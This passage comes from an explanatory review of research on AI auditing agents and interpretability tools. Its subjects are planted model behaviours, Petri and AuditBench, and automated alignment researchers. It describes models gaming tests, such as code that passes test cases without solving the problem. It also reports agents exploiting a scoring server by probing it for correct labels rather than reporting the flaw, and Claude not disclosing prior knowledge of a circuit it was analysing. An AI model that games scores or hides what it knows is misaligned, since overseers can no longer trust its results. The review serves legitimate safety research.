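Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an agent. They ran each tool on the targets and used a judge model, which was told the planted behaviour, to check whether the outputs contained strong evidence of it. Some tools that did well on this test did not improve the agent's success rate. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and identify three causes.

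Agents often left good tools unused or used them badly. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never called it. When prefilling the target's response, agents often chose opening words that the target would probably have used anyway, which revealed nothing new. Scaffolding helps because the tool generates the varied inputs itself.

Other tools distracted agents from methods that would have worked. Honesty steering, which changes a model's internals to make it "more honest", often made targets admit to faults they did not have, and agents spent their effort investigating these false confessions. This is a problem for using the technique to get the truth from a model, because a supervisor reading a false confession would have no obvious way to know it was false.

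In other runs, the agent had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One target writes code that passes the known test cases without solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but agents then asked general questions about puzzles and coding. Another target becomes more and more excited as a conversation continues. Agents read summaries that described this directly but instead reported sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

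The judge model in the tool test only had to recognise evidence for a behaviour it already knew. The agent had to work out what the behaviour was, as a supervisor must in a real audit. A tool's score on the easier test may therefore be a poor guide to how much it would help an agent or a supervisor.

A more capable auditor might use its tools better. Claude Haiku 4.5 was already a small model when Sheshadri and colleagues used it, and they note that scaffolding may matter less as agents become more capable. The 35.5% is best read as the performance of one inexpensive agent with a limited budget. A better agent could call text completion more reliably or recognise a false confession, but it would still need the tool's output to contain something useful.

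### Petri's seed instructions

The summaries in AuditBench came from Petri, an open-source auditing agent that Fronsdal and colleagues released in 2025. People write short prompts, called seed instructions, to tell Petri's auditor model what to investigate. The auditor model turns each seed into a conversation with the target, and a judge model scores the transcript.

Sheshadri and colleagues used the first version of Petri with its 106 default seeds. They ran each seed three times on each target, for up to 15 turns, which produced about 318 transcripts per target. They then kept the 50 the judge rated most concerning or bizarre, and gave the investigating agent access to summaries and full transcripts.

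Both steps limit what the agent can learn. Most of the default seeds set up opportunities for high-stakes sabotage, while AuditBench's behaviours include flattery and defending the dignity of inanimate objects. A target could show its planted behaviour clearly in a situation that no seed created. Even if a conversation brought the behaviour out, the judge might not rate it as concerning enough for the transcript to make the top 50.

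The agents relied heavily on these summaries. Agents that read them questioned the target about a third as often as the default agent did. Half of them used those questions to test ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation, which default agents almost never raised. For the target that cares strongly about animal welfare, the number of successful runs fell from 60 of 64 to 37.

Petri did help with some behaviours. One target agrees with users even when they are wrong, which tends to show only over several turns. The default agent found this in 17 of 64 runs, and the agent with Petri's transcripts found it in 41. The overall rate of 30.9% is therefore a poor measure of Petri as a method. It reflects an agent's use of one set of seeds that were not written to find these behaviours.

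### What white-box access adds

AuditBench does not establish whether a white-box tool supplies new information or just prompts the agent to ask better questions. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these effects by controlling the target's statements about itself.

Researchers trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions according to hidden rules. For example, a model might be given ten facts about a car and decide whether to buy it, using a rule that depends on only one to four of those facts. Some models learned to explain their decisions correctly, others learned to give a confident explanation based on the wrong facts, and a third group had no training in explanation.

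For each target, GPT-5.1 received ten randomly chosen inputs with the target's answers, and sometimes the output of one tool. From these it inferred a rule for the target's decisions. A second model applied that rule to 90 new inputs, and the score was the share of the target's decisions that the second model predicted correctly.

A formula from Zhong and colleagues gives the most a white-box tool could add. Let D be the questions and answers seen so far, V the target's explanation, W the tool's output, and Y the target's decision on a new input X. If Acc* is the best accuracy that any method of prediction could achieve with the given information, then

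0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X)).

The term I(Y; W | D, V, X) measures how much the tool's output adds to what the conversation and the new input already reveal about the decision. If the target's explanation states its rule completely, this term is zero and inspecting the target's internals cannot help predict the decision.

| Information available | No explanation training | Correct explanations | Misleading explanations |
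|---|---|---|---|
| Ten answers only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Answers and the target's explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Answers and relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Answers and the logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Answers and sparse-autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Answers and a program that assumes a decision tree | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

When the explanations were correct, asking the target worked best. When they were missing or misleading, only gradient-based tools reliably helped. These tools estimate how much each part of the input affected the answer. The best of them, relevance patching, added about four or five percentage points.

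Zhong and colleagues also looked at why the other tools failed. Whether a fact mattered to the decision accounted for about 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores, beyond what the fact's name and value explained. For the logit lens and the sparse autoencoders, the figure was about 2% or less. These two tools' scores mostly reflected what the input was about and little of how the model used it.

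The last row of the table makes the white-box gain look smaller still. An ordinary program that knew the rule was a decision tree did almost as well as relevance patching against misleading explanations, with no access to the internals. Knowing what kind of rule to expect was worth about as much as looking inside. (A real auditor usually has neither advantage to start with.)

Asking more questions could also partly replace white-box access. With only three answers, relevance patching led by about ten points where explanations were missing or misleading, and the lead shrank with more answers. However, Pando's questions were random, and an auditor could choose ones that separate the leading hypotheses. It is unclear how much the tools would add to well-chosen questions.

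The experiment also suggests that stronger auditors, even if they use the existing tools better, probably can't make up for information the tools don't carry. Zhong and colleagues chose GPT-5.1 so that tools would not fail because of a weak reader, yet most of the white-box tools still did not help. They then had the coding agent Claude Code spend about 25 hours trying 78 ways to improve the system. Claude Code improved accuracy by one or two points over relevance patching but found no new source of information.

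### Whether planted behaviours resemble natural ones

Researchers call a model with a planted behaviour a model organism, by analogy with laboratory animals. They want an auditor's success on model organisms to predict its success on faults that arise in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that it may not, because narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model, while a natural fault may be spread more widely.

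In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the method of planting a behaviour affects its detection. They gave small language models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They planted each quirk by seven methods and adjusted the training so that the models showed it about equally often. Differences in detection should therefore have little to do with how strong the behaviour was.

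Activation oracles, with a language model interpreting their answers, identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average in the directly trained models, but only 10.8% of the time in models trained with one of the more realistic methods. In that method, Szablewski and colleagues worked the quirk into a stage of the original training where the model learned from pairs of better and worse responses.

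Szablewski and colleagues also gave clean models a quirk by training them to imitate the answers of a "teacher" model that already had it. The average for these "students" was 16.3%, and 5.6% when the teacher had learned from pairs of responses. They suggest that ordinary fine-tuning data has an unnatural style that leaves traces, which students avoid because they see only the teacher's normal-looking answers.

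If that is right, AuditBench's rates for white-box tools are probably too favourable, since both of its planting methods fine-tune a finished model on specially written material. The ranking of tools may also not hold for other planting methods, because in the study by Szablewski and colleagues, which method was easiest to detect depended on the quirk, the tool and the underlying model. AuditBench also doesn't match the strength of its behaviours across training methods, so some of the gap between its document-trained and transcript-trained models could come from how often each model misbehaves.

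The tools' best results also generally required comparing the model with a version from before the quirk was planted, which a developer auditing a new frontier model often does not have.

However, more realism does not always make a behaviour harder to find. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) measured how well models had kept their general knowledge, conversational quality and natural reasoning style. They retrained 80 of Pando's models, many of which had lost some of their ability to hold a conversation. The logit lens improved most on the models that recovered most, so its poor results in Pando may be partly due to damage to the models being audited. On 19 models from Szablewski and colleagues, it also worked better when the model had kept more of its general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76).

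Wang and colleagues planted medical biases in versions of Llama 3.1 8B, such as choosing a lower dose when the patient is Asian. An auditing agent running on Gemma 4 31B investigated 163 of these models, starting from ten examples of biased answers. A white-box tool extracted more information about the racial bias from models with better medical accuracy, but less about a gender bias from models that were better at conversation. These are correlations, and they point in different directions, so nobody can use them to convert a success rate on planted behaviours into one for natural behaviours. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Szablewski and colleagues tested a behaviour that had arisen naturally.

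With black-box tools, the agent succeeded more often on targets that mentioned the bias more often in their written reasoning (a correlation of 0.79). Wang and colleagues had trained the targets only to choose the biased answer and did not train their reasoning, but targets mentioned the bias there anyway. A person reading the same reasoning might also have noticed it.

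## Where questions the supervisors had not considered come from

Whoever plants a behaviour has already thought of it, so tests like AuditBench can show that an auditor answers its designers' questions but provide almost no evidence that it comes up with its own. Gordon said that one of the problems the MIT team still had to solve was working out the right questions to ask about real models. Evidence that agents can raise new questions has to come from audits in which an agent found something nobody had planted, and from AI research in which agents choose their own ideas.

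### Four kinds of novelty

An agent can do something its supervisors had not considered in at least four ways:

- It can design a new experiment for a question that someone has already asked. When MAIA added a bow tie to a face, it was still working on the researchers' question of what the neuron responds to.
- It can propose a new hypothesis, meaning an answer nobody had in mind. Researchers asked MAIA which Labradors a classifier would get wrong, and the answer "black ones" came from the agent.
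- It can raise a new question, about behaviour that nobody asked it to look into.
- It can use a concept or technique that people lack, so that they have to learn it before they can judge the result.

The choices people make when they set up an agent limit all four, though not in the same way.

An agent's tools are the main limit on what new experiments it can try. MAIA could try the bow tie only because its designers had given it an image editor. Anthropic's red-teaming agent can write a system prompt for the target, supply the opening of its replies, return to an earlier point in a conversation to try something else, and invent tools and their results. These abilities allow an enormous variety of conversations but no other kind of experiment. The prompt can also restrict experiments by fixing their order. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues found that their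 agents did worse with a prescribed workflow than with none. Without one, the agents tended to test an idea's main assumption with little compute before starting a full training run.

For new hypotheses, the wording of the task matters more. In FIND, the task directed agents to look for an interval with unusual behaviour. A seed instruction that names sycophancy similarly encourages an auditor to read an odd reply as flattery. A scoring rule can narrow the answers further, as in AuditBench, where only identifying the planted behaviour earns credit.

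Seed instructions limit new questions most directly. In its system card for Claude 4, Anthropic acknowledged that its audit scores depended on a "largely-arbitrary choice of auditor instructions". For example, a model has no wrongdoing to report unless the auditor sets up a situation where some occurs. The choice of auditor model also matters, and Anthropic used several in case one had blind spots. The scoring rule affects which transcripts a person reads, much as Petri's judge determined which ones reached the agent in AuditBench.

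Every function in FIND has a description in ordinary human terms, so an agent gains nothing from having a concept that people lack. A rule that scores only results, such as how well a training method works, can reward such concepts, but it gives the agent no incentive to prefer methods that people can follow.

### The "spiritual bliss" finding

Anthropic calls its best-known unplanted finding the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. (An attractor state is one that a system tends to reach from many different starting points.) In long conversations, Claude Opus 4 often moved from philosophy to profuse gratitude, and then to spiritual or poetic language, sometimes with Sanskrit, strings of emoji or near silence. Anthropic credits its red-teaming agent with surfacing this behaviour.

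Nobody had asked the auditor to look for it. Anthropic had compiled 207 seed instructions by hand and used them to run conversations with each new generation of models. Some told the auditor to tempt the target into evading its safeguards, to argue it into betraying Anthropic, or to act as a deluded user who wanted encouragement. The closest ones told the auditor to talk freely with the target as a fellow AI system, or to put the target in bizarre settings, such as having to communicate in a few meaningless symbols.

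Claude entered the state in automated evaluations as well as in free conversations. It did so within 50 turns in about 13% of the evaluation interactions, including some in which it had a harmful task. In one transcript, where the auditor was trying to bring out dangerous reward-seeking, Claude began by listing darknet nodes and biometric kill switches and ended with short lines resembling Buddhist verse.

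People also chose the length of the conversations, which affected what they found. Most ran to 32 turns. Anthropic extended a subset to 100, which revealed little additional concerning behaviour but generally led to surprising talk of spirituality and gratitude. If every conversation had stopped at 32 turns, the researchers might have taken the few early cases of such talk for oddities.

The automated system used a judge model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to score each conversation from 1 to 10 on ten dimensions, including deception, self-preservation and whistleblowing. None concerned spirituality, although one measured how bizarre the target's behaviour was and another measured how far it departed from a chatbot's usual persona. A high bizarreness score could lead a person to a strange transcript, but it could not show that many transcripts had become strange in the same way. Someone had to compare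 conversations to see that pattern, whereas the auditor's job was to conduct them.

In the interview *Claude Finds God*, Sam Bowman and Kyle Fish of Anthropic said they had seen similar transcripts online and had assumed that such conversations needed a lot of steering. Bowman had written seeds to reproduce another genre from the same part of the internet, which mixed prophecies about the end of the world with the look of a computer terminal. He got almost none of that, and the blissful conversations kept appearing instead.

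Fish saw the pattern in separate experiments, in which two instances of Claude talked to each other with hardly any prompting. He had prepared software to sort the conversations by topic and mood, and spent a night reading them. Almost all had followed the same course, so the people had to recognise that the behaviour, which they had put down to clever prompting, was a default outcome.

They also designed the follow-up, which consisted of 200 open-ended conversations of 30 turns each. The word "consciousness" appeared in every transcript, about 96 times on average. When the two instances could end the conversation, they usually ended it after about seven turns, before the spiritual phase. The cause is still unsettled. Bowman found it plausible that a slight tendency towards warmth grows stronger when two copies of a model respond to each other. Fish was surprised that the conversations went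 to this particular extreme so consistently.

In this case, the agent produced the observations, and people then asked a new question about them: why did such different conversations end in the same place? The behaviour was not entirely new to them, since the system card cites examples that users had posted online.

The agent probably contributed mainly by holding many long conversations, which doesn't require original ideas. Anthropic also asked employees to spend at least an hour each exploring the new models, and they filed more than 100 formal issues, none of which raised a major new concern about alignment. An hour of ordinary use is unlikely to include a 50-turn conversation between two AI systems, while an agent can hold hundreds of them.

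### Agents that do research instead of auditing

Agents that do alignment research provide more evidence about new hypotheses and techniques. Their job is to invent training methods and raise a score, not to audit. The question is fixed, but the agents choose how to answer it.

Wen and colleagues gave their agents a problem called weak-to-strong supervision: how to train a strong model using only the labels of a weaker, less accurate one. (The weak model stands in for people who may one day supervise systems more capable than themselves.) The score is the performance gap recovered,

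PGR = (A − A_weak) / (A_strong − A_weak),

where A is the accuracy of the strong model after training, A_weak is the accuracy of its weak teacher, and A_strong is what the strong model achieves when it trains on the correct labels. A score of 0 means no improvement on the teacher.

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods on a dataset of chat preferences and reached a score of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The score is less impressive because the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, but their best method also did fairly well on new datasets, scoring 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The second method worked on mathematics but worsened the results on code. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top ideas on Claude Sonnet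 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was within the noise.

Much of the variety in the agents' ideas came from people, who gave each agent a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on a few approaches like self-training and made much slower progress, although they still reached almost three times the human baseline. When Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas in advance, those ideas bunched together in the same way, and performance was much worse.

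Still, Wen and colleagues report that the agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. Most of the ideas were simple, but Wen and colleagues call one, "overlap density", alien. It keeps the training examples whose weak labels fit the way the strong model already groups similar texts, for instance because an example's nearest neighbours have the same label. This method scored 0.75. It combines familiar statistical parts in an unusual way, so it counts as a new technique but doesn't require a new concept.

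The cheating may be more relevant to auditing. On the mathematics dataset, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right. On the coding dataset, an agent worked out how to group solutions by the model that wrote them and which groups were more often correct. Agents also extracted correct labels from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Wen and colleagues had put substantial effort into preventing such shortcuts but had not predicted any of these. The shortcuts are worthless as research results, but an auditor that reported them as flaws in the test would have done its job well. The scoring rule led the agents to find weaknesses that people had missed, but it also gave them a reason to exploit those weaknesses instead of reporting them.

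Wen and colleagues say that people could still understand and verify the agents' solutions in far less time than they would have needed to propose them. They expect that rewarding agents only for outcomes would lead to "alien science", in which methods work but nobody can say why. They suggest training agents to make their work legible, though it is unclear how much this would reduce performance.

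### The comparison with 28 human researchers

A later study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), tested agents on ten alignment failures that researchers already know how to measure, including deception, sycophancy and power seeking. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read a shared survey of the literature, propose a method, and use it to train a small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or use any benchmark data.

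On each of three to five benchmarks, the score was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline).

Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean of these, which falls to zero if a method fails to improve even one benchmark. They also rejected methods that significantly harmed the model's general abilities. The best method for each failure beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and the gains largely carried over to bigger models and to Petri's conversations.

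For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of search.

This does not establish that the agents have better ideas than people. The agents could see results and try again for two days, while the researchers could not. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 methods per failure. If all methods were equally good and their scores differed only because of normally distributed noise, the best of 150 would score about 2.6 standard deviations above the true value. The best of four, roughly the number of human ideas per failure, would score about one standard deviation above it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and do not treat the result as a direct comparison. They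 propose that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for methods and people refine what the agents find.

The methods were mostly conventional. Agents working on sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers in 98% of cases, following a published approach. For power seeking, 95% of the methods taught the model to prefer better responses to worse ones, usually with a standard technique. On deception, the best human idea and the best agent idea both centered on training the model to answer under pressure as it would without it. Much of this seems to have come from the literature. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey in a sycophancy test, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, though they tried each condition only once.

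Human guidance made no clear difference here, although Wen and colleagues had found that assigned directions helped a great deal. Thirty runs that started from a human idea did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction, and giving five agents five different human ideas did not help either. One possible reason is that the ten failures already have published remedies that work reasonably well, so agents lose little by converging on them. The obvious approach is more likely to be wrong on a less studied problem.

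The agents could also produce more unusual ideas when the rules required it. In two extra runs, an agent could proceed only if a judge model rated its method novel enough. The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. The human ideas scored 36 and 41, respectively. In Petri's conversations, the more novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. So the usual lack of variety comes from the scoring rule as well as the agents' abilities, and novelty alone is a poor guide to quality.

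No change of this kind would make the agents raise a new question. Chen and colleagues point out that a failure nobody has described has no benchmark, so the agents have nothing to improve. Chen's group suggests training a model on past generations of AI systems to forecast which failures the next generation will have. That would be much closer to what Gordon described, but it is only a proposal.

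Agents have had less encouraging results on more open-ended questions. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), by Kirgis and colleagues, describes agents that did all the engineering on research questions from two unpublished papers. The papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases cannot establish a failure rate, but the people who judged these results knew the questions well, while the more successful studies used a benchmark.

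### Whether people can learn a machine's concepts

A language model learns most of its concepts from human writing, so it is not an obvious place to look for concepts that people lack. AlphaZero, a chess program from DeepMind, is a better one. It learned by playing against itself, without studying human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to extract new chess concepts from its internals and teach them to four grandmasters. They used a white-box method, with researchers in charge of every step:

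1. They looked for directions in AlphaZero's internal activations that separated the lines of play it chose from the ones it rejected. They did not need to know in advance what any direction meant.
2. They kept the directions that another network could learn from example positions, judging this by whether it then chose AlphaZero's moves in new positions.
3. They discarded concepts that were already present in human play, by comparing AlphaZero's games with games between people.
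4. They gave the grandmasters chess puzzles that illustrated the remaining concepts, then showed them AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tested them on new puzzles.

All four grandmasters did better on the final puzzles than on the first ones. This suggests that experts can learn something new from a machine even if nobody has put it into words.

We have several reasons not to expect the same in an audit. The sample was very small, with only four players, all among the best in the world at the subject. The second step also removed concepts that another network could not learn, which probably favoured the ones people could learn too. We therefore can't infer from the result what share of a machine's concepts people could learn.

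How the answers were marked matters even more. A grandmaster's answer was marked right if it matched AlphaZero's, and AlphaZero's strength at chess is beyond dispute. A supervisor has no such reason to defer to an auditor. The supervisor needs to decide whether the auditor's concept describes the target correctly, and learning to apply the concept as the auditor does would not settle that, because people can learn a mistaken concept just as well.

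### How to measure novelty

Schut and colleagues could compare AlphaZero's concepts with a large record of human games. Supervisors rarely leave a comparable record of what they have considered, and after reading a finding it is easy to believe that one would have thought of it. The solution is to write the questions down first:

1. Before the agent starts, each supervisor separately lists the questions they would ask about the target. They add the seed instructions, the judge's scoring dimensions and any relevant reports they have read, and then lock the list.
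2. The agent investigates the target and submits its questions with the evidence for each.
3. Assessors who don't know where each question came from compare the agent's questions with the list. Mixing in questions from people outside the project keeps the assessors from guessing.
4. Other assessors decide which questions are valid, meaning that the behaviour is real and worth knowing about.
5. The researchers count the valid questions that are absent from the list.

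Supervisors should also divide the number of valid, new questions by the total number the agent submitted. If an agent raises 200 questions and eight are both valid and new, it has found something useful, but people also had to review the other 192.

The count depends heavily on how thorough the list is. A lazy supervisor makes any agent look original. If two supervisors work separately, the overlap between their lists gives a rough idea of what is missing. Let the first write n₁ questions and the second n₂, with m in common. A method that ecologists use to estimate animal populations puts the total number of questions within their reach at

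N ≈ n₁n₂ / m.

If the two people list 20 and 25 questions, with 10 in common, N is about 50. They have written down 35 different questions, so perhaps 15 more would have occurred to them with more time. If the agent raises eight valid questions that are on neither list, all eight could be among those 15. The real number within their reach is probably higher than 50, because the formula assumes that the lists are independent, and colleagues tend to think of the same things. Giving a second group of people as much time as the agent had would be a more direct comparison.

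Measuring how varied or unusual an agent's ideas are does not show whether its supervisors had already considered them. Wen and colleagues sorted ideas into 11 families and calculated the entropy of the distribution. Nine agents working in nine different families would score log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, even if every idea came from a textbook. The language model that Chen and colleagues used to judge novelty comes closer to measuring what was new to the supervisors, but it can rate an idea as unusual even when a supervisor has already considered it.

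The hardest part is deciding when a listed question covers a finding. One of Anthropic's scoring dimensions was whether the target did something bizarre, and if that counts as a question, it covers "spiritual bliss" and almost any other surprise. A stricter rule would count a finding as covered only if the test planned for the question would have revealed the behaviour. Even under this rule, the red-teaming agent might get little credit for its most famous discovery. Fish had set up open-ended conversations between two instances of Claude to see what they would do, and those would have revealed the pattern without any auditor.

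## How to test an explanation when there is no answer key

An agent's new question is worth counting only if its answer is correct. FIND supplied a correct description of every function, but nobody has one for a behaviour an auditor has just discovered. A supervisor can instead compare the agent's work with explanations published by human experts, or test an explanation against the target itself.

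### Agreement with published explanations

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, tested a white-box agent on circuits that human researchers had analysed. Most components of these circuits are attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to the current one. In the best-known task, a model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". According to the published account, some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and others, called "name movers", copy the remaining name to the end.

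The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.1. It received 20 example prompts and a list of the components in the circuit, and had to work out what each component did. It could use the logit lens, look at which earlier words an attention head attended to, and list the position of each word in a prompt. It could also use activation patching, which replaces a component's output on one prompt with its output on another and measures how the model's prediction changes. The agent repeatedly formed hypotheses and tested them, often with prompts it wrote itself. Claude then grouped components with similar descriptions.

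| What the model has to do | Model | Components | Groups in the published account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the recipient of a gift | GPT-2 Small | 18 heads | 6 |
| Name the recipient of a gift | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Give a year later than the one stated | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads, 4 feed-forward layers | 2 |
| Complete a three-letter acronym | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads | 3 |
| Give the colour of an object on a list | GPT-2 Medium | 27 heads | 3 |
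| Say what is in a given box | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

A judge model, GPT-5, matched each of the agent's descriptions to one of the published human descriptions for that circuit. For comparison, Haklay and colleagues gave Claude the results of a fixed set of experiments and had it describe each component in a single pass. The agent made 6,382 tool calls, an average of 14.2 per component analysis, and did about as well as this single-pass baseline. Both systems came fairly close to the human descriptions but did not match them consistently.

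This could mean that choosing experiments gained the agent nothing. But Haklay and colleagues found several reasons to distrust the comparison.

One problem is that the human account may be incomplete. The published analysis of Pythia labelled one head a "previous-token" head, one that attends to the word just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this, so Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 pieces of ordinary text. The previous word received the most attention in only 42% of them. It is a matter of judgement whether that justifies the label, but an agent that described the head accurately could lose marks for not matching it. Similarly, the LLaMA analysis classified 40 heads as fetching the right object, but some of them did not clearly do this in a check on 500 examples.

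Claude may also have already known the answers. When Haklay and colleagues asked it about the Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2, it listed the heads by layer and number and described their roles without running any experiments. During the analysis, it had not mentioned recognising the task, and most of its descriptions avoided the original paper's terms, so a supervisor reading the transcripts would have had little reason to suspect that it knew the circuit. On the box task, Claude said it did not know the circuit but still guessed a mechanism broadly like the published one from a single example. Researchers have documented few circuits of this kind, so a model that knows the usual mechanisms can often guess which one applies.

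To find out whether Claude was using its experiments at all, Haklay and colleagues mixed each result with a randomly shuffled copy:

(1 − α) × original + α × shuffled.

Accuracy on the Mary-and-John task hardly changed at lower noise levels but fell substantially once α went above 0.7, so Claude was not relying on memory alone. The results at lower noise are harder to interpret. If the logit lens gives the correct name a probability of 0.9 on every prompt, then at α = 0.7 the name still gets 0.27 from the original result each time, while the shuffled part favours a different word on each prompt. Someone comparing ten prompts could still pick out the name, but someone who remembered the paper would do just as well.

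Scoring only the final answer also ignores what the agent learned along the way. In one run, the agent tested a name mover head on sentences about companies and reported that it worked for people's names but not for companies. A supervisor would want to know that, but it doesn't affect the score when the judge only picks the closest of six published descriptions.

### Swapping components

Haklay and colleagues proposed a test that needs no human account. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should leave the model's output almost unchanged. They made two exchanges for each pair of heads, first of the weights that determine where a head attends (KQ) and then of the weights that determine what it passes on (OV). The distance between two heads is

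dist(h₁, h₂) = ½ (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV),

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the model's next-word probabilities differ before and after the exchange. They averaged this over 40 examples.

A good grouping puts heads close to others in their own group and far from heads in other groups. For each head, let a be its average distance to the other heads in its group and b its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. The head's silhouette score is (b − a) / max(a, b), which ranges from −1 to 1. The grouping's score is the average over all heads.

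| Task | Random groups | Human experts | Agent (mean) | One-shot (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Recipient, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both systems found more structure than random grouping would, but usually less than the experts did. Results varied a lot between runs, so a supervisor could use the score to choose the most coherent run. On acronyms, for instance, the agent's best run reached 0.30, well above the experts' score.

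However, Haklay and colleagues call the test a proof of concept. It checks only which heads belong together, so an agent that grouped the name movers correctly but described them as punctuation detectors would get the same score as one that described them correctly. A low score is also hard to interpret, since the experts' own groups scored only 0.02 on coloured objects. One possible reason is that heads in different layers receive different inputs, so two heads could play the same role and still not be interchangeable. For Pythia, groupings that scored well on the swap test were no more likely to agree with the experts' groups (a rank correlation of 0.03, against 0.32 to 0.74 on the other tasks). The test cannot show whether the experts or the swaps are the better guide there.

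### Predicting what the target will do

A correct explanation should help someone predict how the target will behave on new inputs. Rott Shaham and colleagues scored MAIA's descriptions of neurons this way. Unlike swapping, this method tests the description itself. If an auditor claims that a particular phrase causes a model's mistake, removing the phrase should remove the mistake.

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHIVE, a pipeline that runs such experiments on behaviours nobody planted. It samples 30 responses from a target model to each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots. An investigating model, Claude Opus 4.6, looks for unexpected behaviour in the responses. It then edits the prompt in different ways, collects 30 new responses to each version and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. A thorough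 investigation includes 10 to 15 experiments and costs about $1.90 in model calls.

In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B was explaining code that contained the function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it said that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the real range is 2 to 11. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the mistake appeared in only one of 30 responses. To test other explanations, the investigator also tried removing the surrounding code, which made no difference, and adding a comment explaining the parameters, which helped only a little. So the names "max" and "min" seem to have caused the mistake, even though the arithmetic was in the code.

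Karvonen and colleagues rely on measured results rather than the investigator's written explanations, many of which probably miss part of the cause. From each investigation they took up to four claims that a specific edit would change the behaviour substantially. They counted a claim as true if the edit had shifted the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the shift was 15 points or less. The false claims are hard to dismiss because the investigator had thought each one worth testing.

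They then used the claims to test interpretability tools. A predicting model was given the original conversation and a claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could also call a white-box tool up to five times: a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or a natural-language autoencoder (a language model that describes activations in free text). The table gives the results on 1,294 claims about Gemma. Each figure is the chance that the predicting model gives a random true claim a higher probability than a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

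| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the predictors, and two of them made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The same was true with Qwen3-8B as the target. The tools had done better on some planted behaviours, and Karvonen and colleagues offer a reason. A planted quirk often shows up in the activations as something out of place, such as a secret word that appears nowhere in the conversation. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually in the prompt already, and the tools' output tended to mention both the cause and the behaviour without connecting them. Among 479 true claims, the natural-language autoencoder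 stated the causal link in three.

The natural-language autoencoder's output did make Claude, the predictor, more likely to say that an edit would have no effect. Claude's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true claims.

Prediction tests can also expose explanations that only sound convincing. Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models to explain their own behaviour, then gave the explanations to other models that had to predict the effect of edits. Weak predictors became more accurate, but strong ones became less accurate, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong. These results also show a weakness of the test, which is that the score depends on the predictor as well as the explanation. A predictor that can already work out the answer from the conversation gains nothing from a correct explanation.

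A target's written reasoning needs the same kind of check. Qwen3-8B, asked to choose two shows from a list of 14, picked *Phineas and Ferb* every time and gave its popularity as the reason. When the investigator moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model picked it in only four of 30 responses.

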